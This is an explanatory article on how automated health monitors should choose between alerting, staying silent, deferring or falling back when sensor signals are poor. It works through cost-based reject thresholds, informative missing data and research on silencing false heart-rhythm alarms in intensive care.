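# When automated health and workload monitors should withhold, defer or fall back under poor signal

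## The choice a monitor faces when its signal is poor

An automated health monitor measures something about a person's body or behaviour, interprets the measurement in software and alerts somebody when the result looks dangerous. Bedside monitors do this for heart rhythm and blood oxygen, glucose sensors for blood sugar, watches for falls and irregular pulses, and cameras in cars for drowsiness. Workload monitors similarly use brain, heart or eye signals to estimate how hard a pilot or operator is working.

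All of these monitors depend on sensors that work badly some of the time. An electrode peels off, a watch strap loosens, or a cold finger carries too little blood to measure. The software still has to do something, and every option carries a risk. A false alert, raised when nothing is wrong, wastes attention, and after enough of them people start to ignore alerts. If something is wrong and the monitor doesn't report it (a missed state), the result can be fatal. Withholding an answer technically avoids both errors, but the wearer may still need help, so a person or another system has to take over.

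### From sensor to action

A wrist device that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the wrist, and the blood absorbs some of the light, so the device records a wave called a photoplethysmogram. Software filters the wave, measures the intervals between its peaks, and uses their irregularity to estimate the probability of atrial fibrillation. The device then chooses an action by comparing that probability with a threshold.

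Before interpreting a recording, many devices compute a signal quality index, a number that estimates whether the recording is clean enough to use. The review *Photoplethysmogram Analysis and Applications* explains that if part of the waveform disappears, the software finds the wrong peaks and miscalculates the heart rate, which can set off an alarm for a patient whose heart is fine.

A reading can also be lost entirely, at almost any stage of collection or transfer. *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch* reports losing a substantial share of the data from surgical patients. The investigators suspected causes that included detached sensors, the device's own rejection of poor signals, flat batteries, router problems, interrupted cloud transfers and patients walking out of range, but they couldn't tell which were responsible because nobody had monitored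 the transfers.

At the end of the chain a designer has seven actions to choose from:

- Alert, by sounding an alarm, sending a message or calling for help.
- Stay silent, which everyone nearby will take to mean that nothing is wrong.
- Display "cannot tell". This is abstention: the monitor gives no classification or recommendation for that stretch of data. Often a technical alarm goes with it, meaning an alarm about the equipment rather than the patient.
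- Record the event for somebody to review later.
- Ask for another reading, perhaps once the wearer has tightened the strap and sat still.
- Hand the decision to a person, such as a nurse or the wearer.
- Fall back to a simpler mode that needs less data.

Asking for another reading and handing over to a person are forms of deferral, since the decision passes to someone or something else. Fallback differs because the machine keeps acting. In *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants*, Langanky, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied a controller that adjusts the oxygen supply of very premature babies from moment to moment. When the controller lost its blood-oxygen signal, it switched to a preset "back-up" oxygen level. The team looked for signal loss during 76 prolonged episodes of low blood oxygen, when a level chosen in advance is most likely to be too low.

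A monitor's silence implies that the dangerous state is absent, while abstention makes no claim about it. The two are easy to confuse, and some devices show a blank screen for both, so the wearer cannot tell which one occurred.

### Four problems that need different responses

A noisy signal still contains the information, but it is mixed with interference, usually from movement. In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) added artificial disturbances to simulated 25-second pulse recordings. A neural network that worked from the raw wave detected 92% of fibrillation in clean recordings, but only about 40% when the disturbance mimicked the sensor shifting on the skin for 12 seconds. False alerts barely rose, so the noise mainly caused missed fibrillation.

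The network's own uncertainty was little help. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that flags outputs too ambiguous for a chosen error rate, flagged only 6% of the network's outputs under that disturbance. A second detector, which used measured pulse intervals and a signal quality index among its inputs, lost 31 percentage points of sensitivity, compared with the network's 52, and had 34% of its outputs flagged. At a stricter setting, the order of the flagged shares reversed, so the share of flagged outputs is also an unreliable guide. It is safer to check the recording separately and, since movement usually passes, to try again a minute later.

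When a signal is missing, there is nothing to interpret, but the reason it is missing matters. Smartwatch electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) need the wearer to keep a finger on the device, and *HEART-Watch* (2025) found 12.5% of recording windows weak or invalid while people walked. That cause is harmless and obvious, but others are neither. In *Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring with a Wireless and Wearable Earsensor*, 29–42% of the data from surgical patients was missing overnight, when the investigators had expected little movement. They suspected poor skin contact or weak circulation. The sensor also automatically discarded poor-quality stretches, so some of the missing data had been recorded but was too noisy to keep. If a sensor has fallen off, repeating the measurement won't help, and someone has to go and check it.

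A signal can also be clean but unlike the data on which the software was developed. Machine-learning researchers call this an out-of-distribution input. *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough* (Farahani, Cao and Rahmani, 2026) describes a stress classifier for wrist sensors that averaged 93% accuracy across 15 people but missed every stress window for one of them, Subject 14. No samples were missing and the detected heartbeats were plausible, although the team could not rule out some motion or contact error. Unusually, the link between Subject 14's sweat and pulse signals weakened near the onset of stress.

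The team built a gate that compares such links with each person's own non-stress baseline, then lets the classifier answer, waits for the next window, or abstains. Of Subject 14's 21 stress windows, the gate withheld 3 and the classifier missed the other 18. The evidence that the gate's score tracks accuracy also depends heavily on Subject 14, without whom the correlation in that dataset disappears. Still, the case shows why a quality check is not enough, and why waiting may not help, since the next window from an unusual person is likely to be unusual too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fall between two familiar answers, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data.

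The worst problem is a plausible but wrong reading, because nothing prompts anyone to doubt it. *Evaluation of the performance of three pulse oximeters at different probe positions* tested clip-on oxygen and pulse sensors on awake rabbits. One model failed to show a pulse rate in only 10 of 1,000 measurements, but 301 of the rates it did show were unreliable. When the same device failed to measure blood oxygen, it mostly showed nothing. A blank display prompts the vet to check the probe, whereas a falsely low pulse can lead the vet to treat the rabbit instead, or to miss its real rate. The vet can detect this kind of error only by comparing the reading with another source, such as a second sensor or a heartbeat felt with a hand on the chest.

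### Putting a price on each mistake

The method for deciding whether to answer or withhold an answer comes from work on machines that read business documents. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, wanted a reader for printed characters that could reject a smudged digit instead of guessing. Chow's 1957 paper assigns a weight to each error, rejection and correct answer, then picks the decision with the smallest expected loss. A second paper, from 1970, covers the simpler case in which all errors carry the same loss, and rejects when the probability of the best answer falls below a fixed level. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to a rejection. The rule is then to answer yes when the probability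 of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and reject in between.

Health monitors need to weigh errors unequally because, as Tortorella (2000) points out in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, a missed diagnosis usually does far more harm than a false positive. Let p be the probability that the dangerous state is present, F the loss from a false alert, M the loss from a miss and D the loss from deferring. Correct answers have zero loss. The expected loss is then pM for staying silent, (1 − p)F for alerting, and D for deferring, whether or not the dangerous state is present.

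Let p be the probability that a problem is real, and let M, F and D be the harm from a missed problem, a false alert and a deferral. Staying silent does less expected harm than deferring when pM is less than D, which means p is below D/M. Alerting does less expected harm than deferring when (1 − p)F is less than D, which means p is above 1 − D/F. The monitor should defer when p is between those two thresholds.

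Suppose the harm of a false alert (F) is 1, the harm of a miss (M) is 20, and the harm of asking a nurse to check is 0.2. To minimize expected harm, the monitor should stay silent when the probability of a real problem is below 1%, alert when it is above 80%, and ask the nurse in between. If the monitor can't defer, it should alert when the probability is above F/(F + M), which is 1/21 or about 4.8%.

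| Probability of the state | Cost of silence | Cost of an alert | Cost of deferring | Best action | Best action without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Silence | Silence |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 | Defer | Silence |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Defer | Alert |
| 90% | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Alert | Alert |

Deferral therefore takes cases from both of the other options. The monitor now requests a check for cases between 1% and 4.8%, which a two-option monitor would pass over, and replaces the alarm with this quieter request for cases between 4.8% and 80%.

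Deferring is worthwhile only while its penalty, D, is small. As D rises, the two thresholds move towards each other, and they meet when D reaches FM/(F + M), here 20/21 or about 0.95. Above that value, deferring is never worthwhile. (If both error penalties are 1, the limit is one half, as Chow found for two classes.) Tortorella tried seven sets of penalties on a diabetes dataset, keeping the penalty for a rejection fixed. Rejecting was worthwhile in only three of them, those with the heaviest penalties for errors. In the most extreme of these, the optimal rule gave no answer for 70% of the diabetic patients in the test set and 57% of the healthy ones.

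The value of D is also only right if somebody responds to the request. Suppose the probability is 10% and one request in three goes unanswered. The expected loss from deferring is then 0.2 plus a third of the 2.0 expected from silence, or about 0.87, which is barely below the 0.90 for an alarm that always gets a response. D should therefore differ between a request to a nurse at the next bed and one to a sleeping wearer who lives alone, even if the sensor and the software are the same.

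The rule also assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, which are to be expected when the signal is poor. A probability also may not respond to poor signal quality. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a model to give each heart alarm two scores between 0 and 1, one for the chance that the alarm was genuine and one for the reliability of the evidence. Adding a slow drift to the recordings lowered the reliability score by 0.317 but changed the probability by only 0.003. The reliability score did not improve their decisions, though, so detecting a bad signal is not enough by itself.

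### Rare states

Most states worth monitoring for are rare, and their rarity affects a monitor's alerts more than most people expect. Suppose a dangerous state is present in 0.5% of readings. The monitor detects it in 90% of those readings (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alert in 95% of the others (its specificity).

Out of 10,000 readings, 50 come from the dangerous state, and the monitor catches 45 of them. The other 9,950 readings produce about 498 false alerts. So 45 of about 543 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because the monitor is right 95% of the time and one that never alerts would be right 99.5% of the time.

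In the cost example, 8% lies well inside the range for deferral. To reach the 80% needed for an alert, the monitor would need a specificity of nearly 99.9% with the same sensitivity. It is usually easier to arrange a second test. If an equally good and fully independent test also comes back positive, the probability rises from 8% to about 62%. But a loose strap that produced one false reading can easily produce another, so a second positive reading under the same conditions raises the probability much less.

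### When the gap is itself evidence

If there is no reading, the monitor should fall back on the base rate only if signals drop out equally often in good states and bad ones. In that case it should stay silent and wait for the signal to return, because the base rate of 0.5% is below the 1% threshold. But signals often drop out more in some states than in others. This is called informative missingness, and it makes the gap itself evidence about the person's state.

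Suppose the signal drops out in 40% of emergencies and 5% of normal periods. Among 10,000 periods, 20 of the 50 emergencies have a gap, and so do about 498 of the 9,950 normal periods. The chance of an emergency given a gap is therefore 20 in 518, or about 3.9%. This is above the 1% threshold for deferral, so the monitor should defer rather than stay silent. A monitor that could only alert or stay silent would stay silent, because 3.9% is below its alert threshold of 4.8%, and it would miss all 20 emergencies. With this deferral threshold and base rate, a gap has to be only about twice as common in emergencies as in normal periods before somebody should check.

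The 40% and 5% figures are invented, but the pattern is real. Statisticians have classified missing data by cause since Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Data are missing completely at random when the loss has nothing to do with the data, missing at random when it depends only on observed data, such as recorded movement, and missing not at random when it depends on the lost value itself. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) argues that gaps in body-sensor data rarely fit the harmless first category, because the sensors fail more often during activity and at clinical extremes.

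Blood-oxygen sensors need a pulse of blood in the finger, so they lose their signal when a patient's circulation fails. About 16% of the intensive-care patients screened for *Thermal intervention improves pulse oximetry accuracy in critically ill patients* (2026) had a weak or absent pulse at the sensor. In *Inconsistent Pulse Oximetry Signal in Multiple Sites*, Taha, Malik and colleagues (2025) suggest, from a single case, that failure to get a good signal at several places on the body can be an early sign of severe fluid loss, though not a specific one. The ambiguity is starkest in a flat heart trace, which can mean either a detached electrode or a heart that has stopped.

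Software can create informative gaps even when the signal is clean. Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, trained a filter to separate clean heart recordings from noisy ones, then tested it on a database of clean recordings. It passed 91% of normal rhythms but only 66% of atrial fibrillation and 59% of supraventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm. The filter classified unusual heartbeats as noise, rejecting fibrillation nearly four times as often as normal rhythm. If fibrillation made up 0.5% of recordings and the rest were normal, a rejection would raise the probability of fibrillation to about 1.9%, enough to call for deferral in the cost example. The filter was built in a bachelor's project and trained on data from 24 people, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial devices. An earlier study of intensive-care recordings,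 cited in *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections*, had already concluded that quality checks should be specific to the rhythm.

A missing result can also be mildly reassuring. In *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), which covers 297,861 people, results for the blood protein albumin were missing for 32.1% of those who later lost physical or mental function and for 51.4% of those who did not. Doctors test the patients they worry about, so a missing result here lowers the estimated chance of decline from 11% to about 7%.

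The meaning of a gap depends on people's habits, so it can change when they do. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for routine checks as part of their job evaluation. The entries then appear for every patient, and a missing entry is no longer a sign that a patient seemed well. Ratios like 40 to 5 have to be measured for the device and ward in question, and measured again from time to time.

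### Accuracy on the cases that got an answer

A monitor that can withhold a result uses selective prediction. It gives results only for cases that pass a test of confidence or familiarity, and its developers count errors only on those cases. The share of cases that get a result is called coverage. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to set the test. A designer can fix the coverage and minimise errors, or fix the error rate and maximise coverage. Developers often plot error rate against coverage, as in *Learning to Assess Heartbeat Observability for mmWave Heart-Rate Sensing* (2026), a study of heart-rate measurement by radar.

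Answering fewer cases improves the remaining answers only if the confidence score ranks the cases correctly. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) found that scores mostly met this condition when the uncertainty came from sparse data, but not when circumstances had changed since the data were collected. In a test on film ratings over time, abstaining based on the number of past observations was no more dependable than abstaining at random. A monitor could have the same problem with a patient who has a long, reassuring history but whose condition or medication has just changed.

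Even a good score can overstate how well a monitor performs. In the earlier example, the signal drops out in 40% of emergencies and 5% of normal periods. If the monitor abstains during every gap, its coverage is about 95%, but it sees only 30 of the 50 emergencies and, with a sensitivity of 90%, detects 27. The developer can truthfully report 90% sensitivity on answered cases, although the monitor detected only 54% of all emergencies. Overall coverage hides this because emergencies are rare, so the 95% of normal periods that the monitor answered outweigh the 60% of emergencies. Whether the 20 unanswered emergencies count as failures depends on whether anyone checked when the monitor gave no answer.

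Farahani and colleagues report their stress gate's coverage, 96.8% in the dataset that includes Subject 14, and do not count an abstention as a correct prediction. Their reporting makes it clear why misses among the answered windows fell from 71 to 65. The classifier had not improved, but the gate had withheld six windows that it would have got wrong. The wearer was under stress in all six, and the system still had not detected it.

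## Silencing false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care

In an intensive care unit, electrodes on a patient's chest send an electrocardiogram (ECG) to a bedside monitor, which sounds an alarm when its software detects a dangerous heart rhythm. A missed cardiac arrest can kill within minutes, so manufacturers make the software sensitive, and most of the alarms are false as a result. Researchers have worked for more than fifteen years on a second program that would check each alarm and silence those it classifies as false.

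Unlike the monitors described so far, this second program acts after an alarm has already gone off. The dangerous state is no longer rare at that point, as 29% of the alarms in one large public collection are genuine. Silence now means overruling a warning, so staff will not respond if the warning was right.

### Why the monitors are so often wrong

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm and waveform from 461 consecutive patients in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of rhythm disturbance and found 88.8% of them false. The false share was 67% for asystole, in which the heart has stopped, and 87% for ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can end in cardiac arrest. It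 was only 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which those chambers quiver instead of pumping.

Movement causes many of the false alarms. A patient brushing their teeth can produce fast, repetitive waves on the ECG that look like VT. The electrodes in these units recorded seven views of the heart, called leads, and sometimes one lead stayed clean while the other six showed what looked like a lethal rhythm. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, and often neither was the clean one, so a nurse looking at the monitor would have seen only the artifact.

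Other false alarms came from patients whose heartbeats looked unusual on the monitor. Some people's beats produce only a small spike in certain leads, so the software missed beats and reported a slow or stopped heart. One such patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, although the chest lead showed spikes large enough for the software to count. Pacemakers and bundle branch block, a common conduction fault, widen the spike, which makes ordinary beats look as if they come from the lower chambers. The monitors had a mode for pacemaker patients, but staff had switched it on for only a third of them.

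The nurse scientists could classify 94% of the alarms as true or false using only the seven ECG leads. Most recordings therefore contained enough information to reject a false alarm. Making better use of the existing signals would do more good than having monitors report "cannot tell" more often.

Even a correct alarm may not call for treatment, but the few that do can be critical. The team counted 168 true VT alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

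### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear many false or unimportant alarms gradually become less sensitive to them and respond slowly, inadequately or not at all. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues recall a widely reported death in 2010, when a patient's heart rate fell and the monitor sounded several alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) cites a count by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, of 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths.

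Researchers increasingly measure the problem by whether alarms are actionable. The international standard for medical alarms defines an actionable alarm as one that should lead to an intervention within a set time to prevent or reverse a patient's decline. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet that definition. Two 2026 publications give similar figures. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day, over 80% of which need no intervention, and *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* gives 10–20% as the share that need intervention.

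Figures for false alarms vary much more. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research in which only 15.3% of alarms were false and 70.8% were valid. This can be compatible with the figures on actionable alarms, since a valid alarm may need no action if, for example, a patient's low oxygen level recovers before anyone reaches the bed.

Nurses respond faster to alarms that the monitor marks as urgent. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, timed responses in intensive care units in Istanbul. At the start of the study, nurses took an average of 13 seconds to respond to high-priority alarms, 36 to 57 seconds for medium-priority ones and 43 to 46 seconds for low-priority ones. In three Swedish emergency departments, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in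 *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a serious alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less serious one.

Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, sent observers into two intensive care units in Israel to record how staff responded to monitor alarms. Staff in the children's unit ignored about 35% of alarms, even though the observers counted a raised head as a response. That share barely changed after the hospital let nurses set the alarm limits themselves. For the adult unit, the paper's abstract reports a steady response rate of 50%, but its results table shows a fall from 64% to 45%.

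Alarm fatigue means that each false alarm makes the next genuine one slightly more likely to go unanswered, though how much more likely is unclear. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody knows whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces fatigue. In the Swedish data, the median response to serious alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour, which is a small effect. For less serious alarms, about five extra alarms per hour added a second.

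### The 2015 challenge

Much of the research on silencing false alarms grew out of a public competition run in 2015 by PhysioNet, which shares medical recordings with researchers, and the conference Computing in Cardiology. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) is the organisers' account. They collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, released 750 for training and kept 500 hidden for scoring. Each recording had two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal, from either a light sensor on the skin or a pressure line in an artery.

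The alarms covered five life-threatening arrhythmias:

- Asystole: no heartbeat for at least 4 seconds.
- Extreme bradycardia: a rate below 40 beats per minute for 5 beats in a row.
- Extreme tachycardia: a rate above 140 for 17 beats in a row.
- Ventricular tachycardia: 5 or more beats from the lower chambers at a rate above 100.
- Ventricular flutter or fibrillation: a fluttering or quivering waveform for at least 4 seconds.

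Entrants had to keep or silence each alarm, and the organisers scored them with this formula:

Score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN)

TP is the number of genuine alarms kept, TN the false alarms silenced, FP the false alarms kept and FN the genuine alarms silenced. The factor of five makes silencing a genuine alarm the worse mistake, but the penalty is milder than the factor suggests. At a score of 0.8, silencing one more genuine alarm lowers the score about as much as silencing four more false ones raises it. To maximise its score, a program at that level should silence any alarm with less than a 19% chance of being genuine. In the earlier cost example, the cut-off without deferral was 4.8%.

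The formula also gives no credit for answering "cannot tell". The experts who labelled the alarms could give that answer, but the organisers kept only alarms that at least two experts had reviewed and a two-thirds majority had called true or false. That excluded the alarms for which deferral would be most natural. Such alarms may be rare when experts can see every signal, since Drew and colleagues failed to classify only 15 of their 12,671 alarms.

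The winning real-time entry, which used only data from before the alarm, scored 81.39 out of 100. In a second event, programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm, and the winner scored 85.04. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the real-time winners silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of genuine ones, while the winners with the extra 30 seconds silenced 80% and 1%.

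Waiting for another reading therefore removed most of the dangerous errors. But the American standard for heart monitors required an alarm within 10 seconds of the event's onset. Nurses in Istanbul reached urgent alarms in about 13 seconds on average, so a 30-second delay would be longer than their usual response time, when the patient's heart may have stopped.

### Checking the heart against the pulse

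The organisers gave entrants a simple sample program, which shows the basic method. The alarm comes from the ECG, but a pulse signal measures blood moving through an artery, so a loose ECG electrode doesn't disturb it. The program works in four steps:

1. Check the quality of the blood-pressure waveform.
2. If it is acceptable, calculate the heart rate from it.
3. If there is no blood-pressure signal, do the same with the light-based pulse sensor.
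4. Silence the alarm if the calculated rate falls outside the range that the alarm reports.

Suppose the monitor sounds an alarm for extreme bradycardia, a heart rate below 40 beats per minute, while a clean pulse signal shows a rate of 75. The heart is evidently beating at a normal rate and the ECG has missed some beats, so the program silences the alarm.

The method suits some rhythms better than others. Clifford and colleagues warn that their sample program is particularly unsuitable for ventricular tachycardia (VT) and fibrillation. One possible reason, based on Drew and colleagues' labelling rules, is that blood pressure falls less when VT is relatively slow (100 to 150 beats per minute), so a healthy-looking pulse is weaker evidence that the rhythm is normal.

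Asystole needs its own rule. When the heart stops, the pulse sensor records no regular wave. The sample program's quality check looks for that wave, so it reports a bad signal, as it does when a sensor slips. If a designer treated "bad signal" as a reason to distrust the alarm or withhold an answer, the program would fail in the cases where the patient's heart had stopped.

The sample program avoids this by silencing an asystole alarm only if there is a high-quality pulse signal, because a strong, regular pulse shows that the heart is beating. A poor signal can't confirm or rule out a heartbeat, so the alarm continues. The rule depends on how the quality check works, and the organisers caution that other checks may respond differently. For example, a check that looked only for noise might rate a flat line as clean, and the program would then silence the alarm during a real cardiac arrest.

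A second signal is usually available. In Drew and colleagues' data, 96% of the judged alarms came with a waveform from a blood-oxygen sensor and 28% with one from an arterial line. Asystole alarms have still remained difficult to classify. In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) trained a neural network on the challenge recordings. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random genuine alarm above a random false one, was 0.822 overall and 0.722 for asystole, the lowest of the five types, though only 12 of the 85 asystole alarms were genuine.

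Ramachandran's network silenced 65 of 158 genuine alarms. It assigned more than 80% confidence to 85 of its 117 errors, so deferring every answer with 80% confidence or less would have caught only 32 of them. The test also excluded 252 of the 750 public recordings because they lacked one of four signals, although hospital patients with a missing signal would still need monitoring.

### Keep, silence or defer

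Syed and Yasaei added the missing third option in September 2026. They used VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 VT alarms from three American hospitals, of which 1,441 were genuine and 3,596 false. At least two experts labelled each alarm. Like the 2015 challenge, VTaC leaves out alarms whose label remained uncertain.

Syed and Yasaei's neural network reads the last 10 seconds before an alarm and estimates the probability that the alarm is genuine. As in Chow's rule, the system uses two thresholds. It silences alarms whose probability is below the lower one, keeps those above the upper one and defers the rest for review. Chow derived the thresholds from the penalty assigned to each outcome, whereas Syed and Yasaei start from a limit that at most 5% of silenced alarms may be genuine.

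It would be easy to pick the threshold that met this budget on past alarms, but a threshold can do so by luck. The pair therefore used Learn-then-Test, a statistical method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. Apply each one to a set of labelled alarms and count how many it silences and how many of those were genuine.
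3. From the two counts, calculate an upper limit on the true share of genuine alarms among those silenced.
4. Reject every candidate whose upper limit is above 5%.
5. From those that remain, choose the one that silences the most false alarms. If none remain, silence nothing.

The calculation allows a 5% chance that the chosen threshold exceeds the budget. Testing many candidate thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides the 5% among them and tests each more strictly.

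With more candidate thresholds, each must have silenced more alarms to pass. A threshold that silences only false alarms in the labelled set needs to have silenced 59 if it is the only candidate, 138 if it is one of 59 candidates, and 191 if it is one of 885. If any of the silenced alarms is genuine, the threshold needs to have silenced more.

On VTaC's official test set of 137 genuine and 345 false alarms, the best version of the system used 59 candidates. Syed and Yasaei trained the network three times, with these results:

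| Training run | Alarms silenced | Genuine alarms among them | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 2 | 263 |
| 2 | 259 | 3 | 256 |
| 3 | 256 | 1 | 255 |

On average the system silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. About 60% of the remaining alarms were genuine, up from 28%. Some of these were deferred, which in the paper means they were labelled for later review and alerted nobody. In a real unit, somebody would have to check a possible ventricular tachycardia within seconds. Unless a colleague at a central screen could do that, the deferred alarm would probably have to sound like any other.

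### What the 5% budget covers

The budget limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. A doctor would more likely want to know the share of genuine alarms that the system silences, which can be very different.

Syed and Yasaei show this in a larger test that pools all 5,037 alarms and counts each one across three training runs, for a total of 4,323 genuine alarms. With a 5% budget, the system silenced 105 genuine alarms, or 2.4%. With a 10% budget, it silenced 690, or 16%. It still met the 10% budget, because the budget limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, and 690 is only 6.8% of the 10,138 alarms it silenced. When false alarms are plentiful, a system that silences very many of them can also silence many genuine ones and stay within budget. A hospital that took "10% risk" to mean losing one genuine alarm in ten would lose nearly one in six.

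The statistical guarantee also means that fewer false alarms are silenced. In the pooled test, choosing the largest threshold that had met the 5% budget on past alarms silenced 82.8% of false alarms but broke the budget on new alarms in 10 of 15 runs. Learn-then-Test silenced 57.3% and stayed within the budget in all 14 runs where it found an acceptable threshold.

Testing too many candidates can eliminate the benefit. In a stricter version of the pooled test, which chose the threshold on one set of alarms and checked it on another, a list of 885 candidates produced an acceptable policy in only 1 of 15 runs, while a list of 30 did so in 7. Letting the system choose the length of its list from the first set raised this to 8, although Syed and Yasaei devised that rule after seeing the long list do badly. They had 1,555 labelled alarms, and estimate that for every run to succeed at a 5% budget,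 they would need about 4,000 with 885 candidates or about 2,000 with 59.

All of this assumes that the alarms are independent and that future alarms will resemble those in the test. VTaC has about two alarms per recording, from the same patient and electrodes, so they are not fully independent. Resampling whole recordings instead of single alarms did not change which policies passed, but that is a rough check. The assumption that future alarms will resemble the test alarms is more worrying for a hospital with different monitors or sicker patients, and it has not been tested on data from an outside hospital.

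### A reliability score that did not help

Most of the 885 candidates came from adding the network's reliability score as a second test. One version of the system silenced an alarm only if the probability was low and the reliability was high, so it would defer if a low probability was based on a bad recording. This version combined 59 probability thresholds with 15 reliability thresholds.

Adding the reliability check did not improve on probability alone. At the 5% budget on the official test set, the version with the check silenced 70.4% of false alarms, compared with 74.8% for probability alone, and both versions silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. The researchers then deliberately damaged half of the recordings by removing the pulse signal, adding bursts of noise to the ECG or making its baseline drift. Probability alone still did at least as well in 17 of 18 comparisons. With noise bursts,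 the reliability check lowered the share of genuine alarms among those silenced from 3.5% to 1.6%, but only because it silenced fewer alarms overall.

The longer list of candidates explains part of the failure, but probably not all. In the stricter pooled test, a list of 8 probability thresholds produced an acceptable policy in 6 runs, while a list of 9 combinations of 3 probability and 3 reliability thresholds never did. Syed and Yasaei suggest two other explanations. The faults the score detects may be rare in VTaC, or the score may have learned to recognise the artificial faults used in training instead of the conditions that lead the network to a wrong answer.

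The last explanation matters for any signal quality check that decides when to withhold an answer. Developers should train such a check to predict the classifier's errors, and test whether it does.

### Alarms without a pulse signal

The network had no usable pulse signal in about 6% of the pooled test cases. With a 5% budget, 16 of the 213 alarms the system silenced in this group were genuine (7.5%), 2.6 times the rate when all the signals were present (180 of 6,133, or 2.9%). The group exceeded the budget in two of the three sets of training runs, although the system as a whole always met it.

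The numbers are small, and the same alarms recur across training runs, so the ratio is imprecise. The ratio also covers only silenced alarms, so it doesn't show that a patient without a pulse signal is more likely to have a genuine alarm silenced. On the official test set, the system silenced no genuine alarms among the 35 that lacked both kinds of pulse signal. Still, the pooled result shows how a guarantee that holds on average can hide worse performance in one group.

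Of the 304 alarms without a usable pulse signal, 292 had no pulse channel in the recording at all, so sensor failure at a critical moment was not the usual reason. The system could therefore identify in advance the patients it was least equipped to assess.

The simplest remedy is never to silence an alarm when there is no pulse signal. Syed and Yasaei say this has little downside, and their counts support them. It would have kept 16 more genuine alarms, while letting through 197 (about 3%) of the 6,150 false alarms silenced across the two groups. It is also close to the 2015 rule for asystole, in which only a good pulse signal can override the ECG.

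### Other results on the same alarms

Another system has a higher challenge score on VTaC. In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) trained a network to classify alarms while also reconstructing the patient's blood pressure using a simple model of blood flow through elastic arteries. A movement artifact on the ECG has no matching pressure wave, so learning to reconstruct the pressure makes the network less likely to mistake artifacts for heartbeats. The network does not need the blood-flow model after training.

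The table compares this system with Syed and Yasaei's and with the best network published alongside VTaC in 2023. The percentages in the first two rows follow from each system's reported accuracy and the make-up of the test set.

| System | Challenge score | False alarms silenced | Genuine alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2023 network | 80.08 | 86% | 8.0% |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 85.08 | 87% | 4.2% |
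| Syed and Yasaei, keep or silence only | 83.33 | 82% | 2.9% |
| Syed and Yasaei, with deferral | none | 74.8% | 1.5% |

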